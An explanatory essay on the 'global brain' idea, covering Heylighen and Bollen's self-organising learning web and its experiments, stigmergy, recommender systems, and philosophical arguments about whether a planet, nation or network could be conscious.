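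Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed organising the web automatically according to how people used it. They based the method on psychologist Donald Hebb's rule that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when they are active at nearly the same time. In their version, pages replace the cells and visits replace the activity. Each link has a weight, a number that rises as readers use the link, and readers see the links with the highest weights first.

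Bollen and Heylighen (1996) give three rules in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*. Suppose a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C.

- Frequency: each link the reader follows gains 1, so A→B and B→C both rise by 1.
- Transitivity: A→C gains 0.5, even if no such link existed before, because two pages on the same path are probably related.
- Symmetry: the reverse links B→A and C→B gain 0.3 each, because if A is related to B, then B is probably related to A.

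The transitivity and symmetry rules create suggested links, and the frequency rule strengthens the ones people use. If someone goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese", for example, transitivity creates a bad link from "cat" to "cheese", which stays near its small starting weight if nobody uses it. Bollen and Heylighen regarded the values 0.5 and 0.3 as largely arbitrary, provided that suggestions count for less than actual use. None of the rules lowers a weight, so an unpopular link falls in rank only when others overtake it.

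### A worked example with four pages

For example, four pages might cover dogs, woodland walks, ticks and Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry. Their writers have linked Dogs to Walks, Walks to Ticks and Ticks to Lyme disease. All weights start at 0.

Ten readers go from Dogs to Walks to Ticks. Dogs→Walks and Walks→Ticks rise to 10 each, and the reverse links to 3 each. Dogs→Ticks, which no author created, reaches 5 and appears on the Dogs page as a shortcut. Ten more readers then take the shortcut and go on from Ticks to Lyme disease. This gives Dogs→Ticks another 10 and creates a second shortcut, from Dogs straight to Lyme disease, with a weight of 5. The weights are now:

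| From | To Dogs | To Walks | To Ticks | To Lyme disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | – | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Walks | 3 | – | 10 | 0 |
| Ticks | 3 | 3 | – | 10 |
| Lyme disease | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |

The pages on dogs and Lyme disease started three clicks apart and are now one click apart, although no reader followed the whole chain and each rule used only a reader's last two steps. In this way, rules that use only local information can reorganise a network of any size.

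The weights can also guide a search. Heylighen and Bollen borrowed the method, called spreading activation, from research on memory, where thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall. Suppose a dog owner with an odd rash types "dogs" and "woodland". The search gives 100 units of activation to Dogs and 100 to Walks, and each page passes its units along its links in proportion to their weights. Ticks gets half of the units from Dogs, because that link has 15 of the page's 30 points, and 10/13 of the units from Walks. Its total is 50 + 77 = 127 units, far more than any other page, even though it may contain neither search word. In the next round, Ticks passes 10/16 of its units to Lyme disease, which also gets about 4 from Dogs. Lyme disease ends up with 83, the highest total of that round, so the search leads the owner to the relevant illness even though they didn't know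 to search for it.

Heylighen and Bollen wanted small programs called software agents to carry out such searches across the whole web. An agent would copy itself wherever the path forked and divide its activation among the copies, and each copy would stop when it had too little activation left. They compared this to the way a bat sends out sound in all directions and locates insects from the echoes.

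They regarded self-adjusting links as learning and this kind of search as thinking, and hoped for a further level at which the web would discover new rules. Their example was a web that detects that most documented cases of dogs licking mirrors involve the same nervous disease, and infers that mirror-licking is a symptom. Such an inference can go wrong because a web that learns from what people record and click on is also affected by what they leave out. Vets write up sick dogs, but hardly anyone documents a healthy dog that licks mirrors, so the pattern in the documents might have little to do with dogs in general.

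### The experiments with 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tested the learning rules in two experiments. They took the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts and gave every possible link between them a tiny random weight. A visitor to their server arrived at a random noun, saw the ten words it linked to most strongly, and clicked on the one that seemed most closely associated. The server immediately adjusted the weights and showed the next word with its own list. The first experiment used only frequency and transitivity. The second, three months later, started from new random weights and added symmetry.

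It is not clear how many people took part. The figure is several thousand in the abstract of the 1996 paper, but about 1,200 in its main text, with just over 600 in each experiment. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen explain that 600 was an estimate. Their server counted requests, about 4,600 in the first experiment and at least 6,000 in the second, and visitors made about ten selections per session. If hardly anyone came back, the 6,000 requests came from about 600 people, but the 4,600 came from only about 460.

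The networks organised themselves quickly. At the start, the ten links from "mind" led to words such as "table", "order" and "party". After 600 selections across the network, "thought", "idea" and "research" had risen to the top of the list, and after 4,200 it also included "knowledge", "view", "education" and "theory". At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second network began as suggestions based on transitivity or symmetry that visitors then chose.

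The words also formed groups, although the rules dealt only with single links. The second network produced nine clusters, to which the researchers gave names such as "Time" (day, week, century), "Control" (authority, power, influence) and "Cognition", the largest. Bollen and Heylighen thought that nearly every word was in the right place, but the published clusters contain only 83 of the 150 nouns. The clusters also reflect the visitors' associations as much as the words' meanings, and a careful editor might have questioned some of those associations. "Woman", "girl" and "wife" were grouped with "love" and "bed" under "Intimacy", while "man" and "boy" were grouped with "life" and "health" under "Vitality".

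The main fault Bollen and Heylighen reported was that popular words drew nearly all the traffic. In the first experiment, almost every path ended in one cluster of closely linked words, so words outside it had few visitors and their links changed little. Symmetry helped in the second experiment, because every well-used link into the cluster created a weaker link back out. People also tend to choose from the top of a list, so links might have stayed there just because they started there. But the clusters in the final networks overlapped by 76%, despite different starting weights and different visitors. This suggests that the starting order did not matter very much, although Bollen and Heylighen did not consider two experiments enough to settle the point.

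Bollen and Heylighen therefore turned to simulation. *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web* describes a program that browsed according to a fixed map of associations and trained 20 networks with 3,000 clicks each. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the networks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average and with the program's own map at 0.82. So the rules can recover a set of associations from browsing alone, at least when the browsing is consistent. The simulation could not show how well the networks would match the associations of real people, because a program did all the browsing.

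Spreading activation was tested more informally. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen reports that he and Bollen used the finished network to play a television game in which players guess a word from clues. Given "control" and "society", for example, it produced "government". He judged that it played about as well as a human within its 150-word vocabulary, but gave no scores.

These results support only the claim that a few simple rules can turn many people's clicks into a sensible map of common words. They do not show that such a map helps anyone find things, because visitors were told to wander by association rather than look for something, and nobody compared search times with and without the learned links. A single noun is also much easier to judge than a web page, whose title may suggest more than the page contains.

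### Why nobody tried it on the whole web

In 1994, two years before the papers appeared, Bollen and Heylighen had set out a three-stage plan on Principia Cybernetica Web: first the nouns, then pages of text, and possibly the project's own website. Running the algorithm on the whole web was a much larger ambition, and about a decade after the experiments, Heylighen acknowledged in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that this had not yet been done.

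Part of the obstacle was technical. The noun network ran on one server, which could track every step a visitor took. On the web, a path from page A to B to C could cross three servers with different owners. When a reader moved from B to C, the standard protocol gave C's server the address of B, which was enough for symmetry. Transitivity also required the address of A and a message to A's server to strengthen its link to C. Web pages also had their links written into the text, so a server could not easily add new ones. Bollen and Heylighen suggested listing the learned links at the bottom of each page and giving no bonus when a reader turned back immediately.

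Getting people to agree was harder, because everyone who ran a server would have had to adopt the same rules and let strangers' clicks alter their pages. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web predicted technical, economic and political problems with this, and mentioned an easier route through one huge database of all the links and their weights, like those that search engines keep. It described this as probably only a short-term solution, because a central database fits badly with a brain that nobody is supposed to control.

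Another worry was that a web shaped by popularity would suppress unpopular ideas. The FAQ replies that learning adds links and never removes the ones an author has made. It adds that different communities visit different pages, so the links on a page about quantum gravity would follow the tastes of physicists rather than the general public. This is a good answer for small communities with their own pages, but a weaker one where a minority and a majority use the same page, because visitors may not see links far down the list. In the noun experiments, only about one visitor in four asked to see more than the first ten words. If the same share continued from each set of ten to the next, about one visitor in sixteen would see a link in the third set.

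### Stigmergy and Wikipedia

The learning web is an example of stigmergy, in which individuals coordinate through the traces they leave, as ants do with scent trails. When a reader clicks on a link, the click changes the link's weight, and this trace influences what later readers do. Readers can coordinate this way without knowing about each other or wanting to help.

Heylighen distinguishes two forms of stigmergy. Quantitative stigmergy ranks options that already exist, as scent trails and link weights do. Qualitative stigmergy creates something new, as when a wasp adds cells to a nest and so changes where the next wasp can build. Wikipedia is his main example of the qualitative form. Someone writes three sentences about a bridge, a later reader adds the missing construction date, and a third, who knows that the date is wrong, corrects it. Each of them can see from the unfinished article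 what needs doing, without a plan or a manager. Useful additions tend to survive and poor ones to disappear, so the article improves by variation and selection.

Heylighen adds that the contributors to an article have generally never met or communicated directly. That is probably true of most small corrections, but on disputed subjects editors argue at length on discussion pages, appeal to written policies and ask administrators to step in. Stigmergy explains very well how thousands of strangers can assemble an encyclopaedia. It explains less well how they settle disputes over its content, for which Wikipedia relies on rules and officials, as older institutions do.

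Heylighen expects stigmergy to produce such institutions by itself in the long run. He argues that a medium carrying people's traces gradually becomes a mediator that directs those people, as tracks became roads with lanes and signs. But someone had to decide where to put the signs, and although traces can show which routes people take, an authority still has to choose which side of the road they drive on.

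### Challenge propagation and the "Internet brain"

In the learning web the pages are passive, and only the readers and the agents act. Heylighen's later research group in Brussels, the Global Brain Institute, worked on a more general model called challenge propagation, in which every part of the network can act. A challenge is any problem or opportunity that prompts an agent to do something. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a program. It deals with as much of the challenge as it can and passes on the rest.

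Suppose a farmer posts a description of several sick cows online. A translation program puts it into English. A vet abroad recognises the symptoms but doesn't know which medicines the farmer can buy, so the vet forwards the case to a pharmacist near the farmer. The challenge changes at every step because each agent solves part of it, whereas activation in the earlier model varies only in amount as it spreads.

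*Cognitive Development of the Web* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), an essay from the Institute, describes the kind of agent that such a network needs. A cognitive agent selects which events matter to it, then selects an action. If the action succeeds, the link between event and action strengthens, and if it fails, the link weakens, which the rules for the noun network did not allow for. The definition is meant to apply on any scale, from a single person to the entire web. It counts a thermostat as a rudimentary cognitive agent, because its response to a change in temperature depends on its current state, but excludes a pocket calculator, whose display depends only on the buttons pressed. Since even a thermostat qualifies, knowing that the web does too would tell us little about how intelligent it is.

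The Institute's researchers intended to explore challenge propagation with computer simulations. A simulation can show whether challenges reach suitable agents under rules that a programmer has chosen. Testing whether real people and machines solve more problems this way would require a trial with real participants, and there seems to have been none, even one as small as the noun experiments. The model is more general than the learning web but has less evidence behind it.

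Two Chinese researchers, Liu and Shi (2018), take a different approach in *Research on Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, defining the "Internet brain" as a giant system that grows more and more like the human brain as the internet evolves. They trace the model to a paper that Liu and another colleague published in 2008. The system has counterparts of the visual, auditory and motor systems, of touch and memory, and of the central and autonomic nervous systems. Through them it connects people, AI systems and tools, and even rivers and mountains. It reacts through a "cloud reflex arc" in which, for example, a camera detects smoke, a program in a data centre recognises a fire, and a sprinkler switches itself on.

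Liu and Shi report no test of their model, and it is hard to think of one it could fail because, as with Miller's checklist for living systems, one can nearly always find a match. Bollen and Heylighen's claims about the learning web are riskier, since they would have been wrong if readers' clicks had left "mind" linked to "table" and "party". The two models also differ in what they treat as important. A web in which no link ever changed would still have cameras for eyes and data centres for a memory, so it would keep most of its resemblance to a nervous system. But it would not learn, so by Heylighen and Bollen's standard it would fall well short of being a brain.

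### Do search engines and recommender systems fulfil the proposal?

The web now routinely does much of what Heylighen and Bollen wanted, though not in the way they proposed. PageRank, the method that made Google's search engine successful, scores a page by the links that lead to it, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more. In its basic form, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. This closely resembles spreading activation, but the links come from authors, so in the example above PageRank would use only the links in the original chain of four pages and none of the shortcuts that readers created. Heylighen counts PageRank as quantitative stigmergy because it turns the separate decisions of many authors into a ranking that helps everyone else.

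Recommender systems are closer to the readers' side of the proposal. An online bookshop that lists what other buyers also bought has learned links that no author made. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web calls this technique, collaborative filtering, a simpler and more static version of web learning. It objected that such systems ignored context, because a page that suits you now may be useless an hour later, when you have moved on to another subject. That objection is much weaker now that many recommenders adjust their suggestions as a person browses.

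These systems do much of what the proposal described. They learn from use, create shortcuts and find related items that a user could not have named. Their intelligence is also distributed to a considerable extent.

They differ from the proposal in who controls them. Heylighen and Bollen wanted the learned links to belong to the web itself, where anyone could follow them and any server could contribute. A company keeps its weights in its own database, usually in secret, and can change the rules whenever it likes. In the example with four pages, the strongest link from Dogs has a weight of 15, built up by ten readers who followed it and ten earlier readers who passed through Walks. If the owner of the database added a link from Dogs to a shop that sells tick collars and gave it a weight of 20, the shop would go to the top of the list, even though no reader had chosen it and the learning rules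 had not changed.

Privacy has also turned out differently. The FAQ argued that a learning web needs to record only how often people go from one page to another, not who they are, and that a user's personal profile could stay on the user's own computer. It admitted that many firms were already collecting personal information about their customers. Companies that earn money from advertising have a strong reason to keep individual profiles, even where the learning rules don't need them.

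Whether these systems count as a global brain depends on how strictly one reads Heylighen's condition that nobody controls it. A search engine fails the condition if control means the power to change the rules, because its owner has that power. The owner's control has limits, since the owner cannot dictate what millions of people search for or link to, and would lose users if the results became useless. But a newspaper proprietor's control has similar limits, and people still regard the proprietor as in control of the newspaper.

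Heylighen expects a regulating body to step in now and then, and the FAQ models it on the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards. Such a body would represent all users and have no business of its own to promote, but it would still have to decide what the algorithms should favour. People who disagree about that would have the same reason to distrust it as Rayward had to distrust Wells's editors.

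## A planetary consciousness

Some writers use "global brain" for a whole that has, or will one day have, experiences of its own, in addition to those of the people in it. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the whole, just as there is something it is like to have a toothache. A web that learns from its users could become very good at answering questions without feeling anything.

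Accounts of such a mind differ on whether people would share its experiences. Heylighen quotes Edgar Allan Poe, who imagined the Earth as a vast sentient whole that notices us about as much as we notice the microbes in our heads. If Poe was right, no human would feel what the planet feels. Mystical writers hope instead that each person's separate self will merge with humanity and perhaps with the whole world. Religious readers may see that merging as union with God, which goes well beyond everyday experience.

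### Teilhard's law and his noosphere

Teilhard de Chardin gave the best-known argument for a planetary mind. His law of complexity and consciousness holds that the two increase together in evolution, as living things acquire more connections between their parts. The human brain, with its billions of connected neurons, is therefore the most complex and most conscious product of biology. Teilhard thought the process was continuing in the noosphere, where trade and communication were drawing people together. He expected the Earth to be enclosed in "a single thinking envelope" with "a sort of super-consciousness". The Vatican suppressed his unorthodox views, and his major works came out only after his death in 1955.

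Early internet enthusiasts took up the idea. Utopia or Dystopia's *Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist* (2013) cites a *Wired* journalist who linked Teilhard's prophecy to the internet and quoted the activist John Perry Barlow: "With cyberspace, we are, in effect, hard-wiring the collective consciousness."

The law is plausible as a rough generalisation about animals, since most people would say a dog has a richer mental life than a worm. But the number of connected parts is a poor guide to consciousness even within one brain. The cerebellum holds about four fifths of a person's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, though they move clumsily. Some kinds of complexity evidently matter much more than others, and the law does not specify which. All the evidence for it also comes from individual animals, so applying it to a network of eight billion people is a guess.

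The biologist Peter Medawar attacked Teilhard's reasoning in his 1961 review of *The Phenomenon of Man*. He called most of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits", and thought Teilhard could be acquitted of dishonesty only because he had first deceived himself. Medawar quoted Teilhard's aphorism that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it seems vitally necessary to us. But a farmer's need for rain during a drought is not evidence that rain will come.

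Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had been kinder the year before. In a review excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he admired many passages but complained that people with opposite views could read the book with equal enthusiasm. The term "super-consciousness" is ambiguous in this way. It could mean one new subject that has experiences, or it could mean people thinking together, like the staff of thirty laboratories working on the same vaccine, who can share all their results without forming a new subject.

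Part of the idea of the noosphere survives Medawar's criticism. The layer of communication exists whether or not Teilhard's law is true. The law is needed only for the further claim that this layer is, or will become, conscious.

### Russell's collective awakening

Peter Russell offered a simpler version of Teilhard's philosophy. He argued that society resembles an organism, then turned to its mental development, in which computers played only a minor part. He put his hopes in meditation and similar techniques, which he thought could help people everywhere work together more deeply. On his website's page for *The Global Brain*, the internet has a larger role, but collective consciousness still depends on a spiritual awakening.

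A review of a later edition of *The Global Brain* quotes Russell as saying that we are ready for a "shift from personal to global consciousness". Like Teilhard's term, this could mean that many people come to care about the whole planet, or that a single mind comes to exist on a planetary scale. Meditation could plausibly change what people care about. But if a thousand people meditate on the same candle flame, they have a thousand similar experiences, and the similarity does not create an additional one. A single mind would also require something to join their experiences together, and meditation acts only on the brain of the person who meditates.

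The American futurist Jerome Glenn looked to technology for that connection. He proposed that human awareness and the devices that sense and process information would gradually merge into a continuum he called Conscious-Technology, and that the result would resemble what mystics call enlightenment. Like Turchin's linked nervous systems, this would connect people physically, but it leaves open whether they would become one conscious subject.

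### The threshold argument

Russell also had an argument from numbers. According to a summary by Peace Child's *The Global Brain*, he reasoned that ten billion atoms make a living cell and ten billion cells make a brain, so ten billion people will make a global brain. The German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress added the condition that the parts must also communicate quickly and intensively. The combined argument runs as follows:

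1. A complex system tends to jump to a new level of organisation once it has enough parts and they exchange information fast enough.
2. The human brain reached such a level with about ten billion neurons.
3. Humanity is approaching ten billion people, and the internet connects them ever faster and more densely.
4. Humanity will therefore soon reach a new level too.

The jump in the first premise is a phase transition, like water freezing. Cooling water from 10 °C to 1 °C changes little, but cooling it a few degrees more turns it into ice. Such transitions are common, but each substance has its own threshold. Pure alcohol stays liquid down to about −114 °C, which nobody could work out from the freezing point of water. Similarly, we could not work out the threshold for people from a threshold for neurons, because people and neurons are very different components.

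The figures do not match very well either:

| | Human brain | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | About 86 billion neurons | About 8.3 billion people |
| Links per part | At least 1,000 synapses | Perhaps 150 regular contacts |
| Total links | At least 86 trillion | About 1.2 trillion |
| Time between signals | Milliseconds | Seconds to days |

The figure of 150 is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. To match even the low estimate for the brain, everyone on Earth would need about 10,000 contacts. Population growth won't close the gap in the number of parts either, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Russell's step from atoms to cells is even further off, because a typical human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms.

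Heylighen, who used a round figure of 100 billion neurons, considered the argument no more than "a coarse analogy". Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues replied in *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain* that when a transition depends on several quantities, such as size and speed, the critical value of each can easily shift by a factor of ten, so faster communication could make up for fewer parts. They added that many of the brain's neurons contribute nothing to intelligence. This helps their case, since the cerebral cortex, which does most of the brain's thinking, has only about 16 billion neurons.

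But the threshold predicts less the more it can move. If it could be ten times lower or higher than ten billion, the new level might have emerged around 1800, when humanity reached one billion people, or it might require 100 billion, which humanity will probably never reach.

As further support, Gershenson and colleagues mention ant colonies, some of which contain roughly ten billion neurons in total and show a form of intelligence. This changes what is being counted. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, so such a colony has around 40,000 ants, and it is intelligent with far fewer than ten billion parts if the parts are ants. If they are neurons, a single human already exceeds the threshold, and humanity passed it in prehistory.

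Matching numbers are also easy to find by accident. The same paper reports that recordings from a conference in Texas drew about a thousand accesses a week, which is close to the number of neurons that fire together when a brain binds the features of an object into one perception. The researchers acknowledge that this may be a strange coincidence. The match also depends on counting accesses by the week, since the daily figure would be under 150.

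Even if the argument worked, the new level need not be conscious. A mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, and most people believe it can feel pain, so ten billion is not the threshold for experience. The new level need not be pleasant, either. Gershenson and colleagues count terrorist networks and spam among the structures that have already emerged, and compare them to migraines and epileptic seizures.

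### The web as a global workspace

Heylighen's own argument relies on how the brain coordinates its work rather than on how many cells it has. It draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel with few direct connections. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space where all of these processes can use it. For example, someone who smells smoke while reading stops following the story, remembers the pan on the stove, gets up and shouts to the others in the house, because memory, movement and speech can all use the same information.

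In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen suggests that people first build such a workspace outside their heads. When you write notes on a hard problem, one mental process produces a result on paper, and other processes can then build on it. Children talk to themselves aloud in the same way, and later learn to do it silently. He concludes that the web is a similar workspace for humanity, and that the new ideas people develop on it are the thoughts of the global brain.

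*Noospheric Consciousness* (Beigi and Heylighen, 2021) compares the information stored on the web with the subconscious, so most of the web would not be conscious. Anyone can look up how to treat tuberculosis, for example, but that knowledge mostly goes unexamined. In 2021, by contrast, people all over the world were passing on, disputing and revising ideas about COVID-19, so on this account the global brain was consciously attending to the pandemic. An idea that circulates enough "ignites" and stays in wide circulation for a time. Once people agree on it, it can be recorded in a Wikipedia article and return to the background.

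Under the theory, the web must meet at least three conditions. The workspace must have a small capacity, so that items compete for it and only a few get in. Those items must reach nearly all the specialised processes, including those that had no part in producing them. The processes must then act on the items in ways that together form a response by the whole web.

COVID-19 came close to meeting all three in the spring of 2020, when within weeks the same news changed what governments, laboratories and households did. On an ordinary day, however, a farmer in Peru and a student in Japan read about different things in different languages, and nothing forces one topic off the web to make room for another. People can also message one another privately without going through a shared forum. For most purposes, the web seems to contain many small workspaces that occasionally join into a large one.

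Beigi and Heylighen distinguish open collective consciousness, which keeps absorbing new observations, from a closed kind that rejects whatever does not fit, as in cults and conspiracy theories. *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021) likewise warns that circulating ideas may settle into a pattern too rigid to take in new information. Beigi and Heylighen propose self-awareness as a remedy, and they see a beginning of it in the debate on how to redesign social media to limit fake news and echo chambers. These distinctions between good and bad ways for a society to think would be just as useful if the society felt nothing.

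The workspace comparison can show at most that the web does some of what consciousness does in a brain. That is enough for Heylighen, because he thinks higher-level consciousness is just the working of such a space. Anyone who thinks experience requires more than this will need another argument that the web is conscious.

### The population of China as a brain

The philosopher Ned Block devised a thought experiment to test whether organisation is enough for experience. He was challenging functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, such as how it responds to inputs, affects other states and produces behaviour. On this view, anything with the same organisation as your mind has your mental states, whatever it is made of.

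Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, begins with an artificial body like yours whose head contains a group of tiny men, a panel of lights for the senses and buttons for the muscles. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man has a single job: when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, he presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Each of the others follows a similar rule, and the rules together describe everything your mind does. Block then replaces the tiny men with the billion people of China, who use two-way radios and read the current state from satellites. For an hour the body behaves exactly as you would. (In many retellings each citizen plays the part of a neuron, but in Block's version each follows one rule.)

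If functionalism is true, this system can be in pain. Block finds that absurd. We can explain the body's wincing without supposing that anything hurts, because people designed the system to imitate someone who winces. One might object that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd with radios. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, and we have no such knowledge about crowds. He gives less weight to the objection that the system would be too slow to have a mind. If we met intelligent beings whose conversation we could follow only with time-lapse films, we would not deny them minds for that reason.

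Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a more serious difficulty. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports their calculation that an adequate set of rules would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people, whereas the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so our sense that it would feel nothing is weak evidence. The version with neurons is easier to imagine, but it would still need about sixty times the population of China.

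Neither answer gives much support to the idea of a conscious global brain. If Block's system would not be conscious, then the right organisation is not enough for consciousness, and the web could work like a global workspace without feeling anything. If the system would be conscious, that is because it exactly copies the organisation of a human mind, which the internet does not.

### Is the United States conscious?

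Eric Schwitzgebel argues from the opposite direction, starting with a real group. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, assumes materialism, the view that we have experiences because the matter we consist of is organised in the right way. His argument has four steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require great intelligence.
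2. Aliens that behaved like us would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of those aliens could consist of separate parts. He imagines squid that think with detachable limbs linked by light signals, and mammoth-like creatures whose heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons.
4. The United States has the features that materialists think make such beings conscious, and has them to at least the same degree as a rabbit.

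His fourth step requires both a large flow of information and a use for it. Each of about 300 million Americans has some 100 million light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the country has around 100 trillion connections, as many as he estimates for a brain. Counting 150 contacts per person, as in the threshold argument, gives a far smaller total, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a link. The United States uses information to pursue goals, react to attacks, negotiate with other countries, and monitor itself through its census and government departments.

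The philosopher David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the country's abilities may come mainly from its citizens' abilities and very little from how they interact. A giant robot steered by two people who talk to each other would behave intelligently, but few people would say it had a mind separate from theirs. Schwitzgebel replies that conscious animals also depend heavily on what their parts can do, since a rabbit's visual system may detect a snake largely by itself and pass the result on. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two.

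Another objection comes from Andy Clark's view that consciousness needs the fast, synchronised activity found in brains. Schwitzgebel answers that we would hardly deny consciousness to aliens who behaved like us just because their thoughts took hours. This reply works only if behaviour is good evidence of experience in unfamiliar beings, which Block disputes.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer defended materialists who reject the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016) that, among other things, Kammerer's principle looks ad hoc. He returns to the argument in *The Weirdness of the World* and answers six objections. He has never been certain of the conclusion. In the original paper, he allows that the argument may instead be a challenge to materialists to find better criteria,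 or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

A conscious United States would not be a planetary consciousness, and Schwitzgebel suspects that humanity as a whole may not be conscious. Humanity has no foreign policy and no neighbours to talk to. It occasionally acts as one, as when it eradicated smallpox and phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, but it does so far less often than a rabbit responds to events around it. The argument therefore gives more support to a few hundred national minds than to a global one.

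### Conscious parts inside a conscious whole

A conscious planet would have conscious people as its parts, and some theorists deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. To rule out swarms of bees, the philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that no being that can feel pain has parts that can each feel pain. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a reason for the denial. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the information in a whole system that its parts do not have separately. A camera sensor may have millions of light detectors, but each works alone, so the sensor integrates almost no information.

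Tononi adds the exclusion postulate, under which only the system that integrates the most information is conscious when one integrated system lies inside another. If two people in conversation each scored 100 in some invented unit and the pair scored 3, the two people would be conscious and the pair would not. If surgeons then connected their brains so closely that the pair scored 101, the pair would become one mind and the two original people would cease to be conscious.

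At present the theory therefore supports attributing consciousness to people rather than to the planet, because information flows far more densely within each brain than between brains. Under the theory, a planetary consciousness could arise only by extinguishing ours, a bleak counterpart to the mystics' merging of selves. This is a problem for Beigi and Heylighen, who draw on the theory but describe a collective consciousness among people who remain conscious themselves.

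Schwitzgebel finds the postulate hard to believe. An election with enough ballot measures might in principle integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would then make every voter lose consciousness, though they would all behave as before. Tononi defends the postulate by appealing to Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than one needs, and by arguing that it would be odd for two people in conversation to form a joint mind. But his theory already implies that a single light detector is slightly conscious, so oddity is a weak reason to deny that groups are conscious. The postulate may well be wrong, but without it the theory could imply that a great many groups have minds, and a planetary mind would then be nothing special.

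### Intelligence without experience

Many authors claim only that the global brain is intelligent. Evidence that a network solves problems is not evidence that it feels. A chess program's victory over a grandmaster gives us no reason to think it enjoys winning, and a rabbit can be frightened without being good at reasoning.

| Source | Is the whole intelligent? | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Teilhard | Yes, increasingly | Yes, as a super-consciousness |
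| Russell | Potentially | Yes, after a collective awakening |
| Gershenson and colleagues | Increasingly, as information flows faster | No claim |
| Beigi and Heylighen | Yes | Yes, in the sense of a shared workspace |
| Schneider | Yes | No claim |
| Schwitzgebel, on the United States | At least as much as a small mammal | Probably, if materialism is true |

Heylighen's position is less clear. His 2011 review requires a global brain to make decisions, solve problems, learn and discover ideas, all of which it might do without conscious experience. Yet the review ends by describing a system with "a higher level of intelligence and consciousness". Others still treat intelligence and consciousness together. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) suggests that adding AGI to a global brain could raise both humanity's consciousness and its ability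 to solve problems.

Claims about a network's intelligence are much easier to check than claims about its consciousness, because researchers can give the network and its best members the same problem and compare their answers. No comparable test exists for a planet's experiences. Asking the planet would not help, because any reply would come from a person or a program whose own workings could explain the words.

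## The Global Brain Group, and its two kinds of mind

In 1996, Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group. Many of the authors discussed so far joined, including Turchin, Russell, Stock, de Rosnay and Mayer-Kress. The members meant different things by "global brain", and even the two founders had different goals. Heylighen hoped for a network that would make people more intelligent, while Goertzel was trying to build an artificial mind that would run on the internet.

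### From Principia Cybernetica to a closed mailing list

The group grew out of the Principia Cybernetica Project, whose members were collaborating online on a philosophy based on cybernetics and evolution. In *Francis Heylighen*, a profile of his co-founder, Goertzel writes that Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn started the project in 1989, but Heylighen recalls joining a year later. The project's website opened in 1993, when the web was so small that the site was for a while among the largest and most popular.

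The project's members already differed about how shared knowledge should grow. In Goertzel's account, Turchin wanted brilliant scientists to refine one another's concepts step by step, which Goertzel considered rather elitist. Heylighen and Bollen's learning web relied on many ordinary users instead, in the hope that their errors would cancel out.

Principia Cybernetica Web added a page about a "Global Brain" study group on 4 October 1996. At first, only people who had published on the subject could join the group's mailing list. The ten or so members wrote so little that they eventually admitted others whom they approved. By 2000, anyone could apply by explaining their interest, and the original group had become a steering committee behind the scenes. In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen hoped that this committee would serve as an "authoritative" body for important decisions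 about the global brain. But its members had chosen one another, so it is unclear why anyone else should have accepted their authority.

### Goertzel's Web mind and societal mind

Goertzel used "global brain" for any worldwide intelligence that emerges from many parts, and in the late 1990s he distinguished two kinds. A global Web mind would be an AI system spread over tens of thousands of organisations' private networks. It would be physically separate from people, but they would interact with it through their computers, and it would learn from their questions and work. A global societal mind, such as Russell's awakened humanity, would consist of human society itself, using the internet as one of its tools.

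Goertzel thought a Web mind could lead to a societal mind in two ways. People might join it physically, by uploading their minds into computers or connecting their brains to the network, or just by doing more and more of their work and leisure online. For example, if doctors in three towns each asked the Web mind about an unusual rash, it could notice the pattern and alert all three, who would then be working as a group without having arranged to.

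He was less specific about the opposite direction. He expected a societal mind to depend heavily on the internet. That is plausible, but a society can use the internet heavily without anyone building an AI that spans it.

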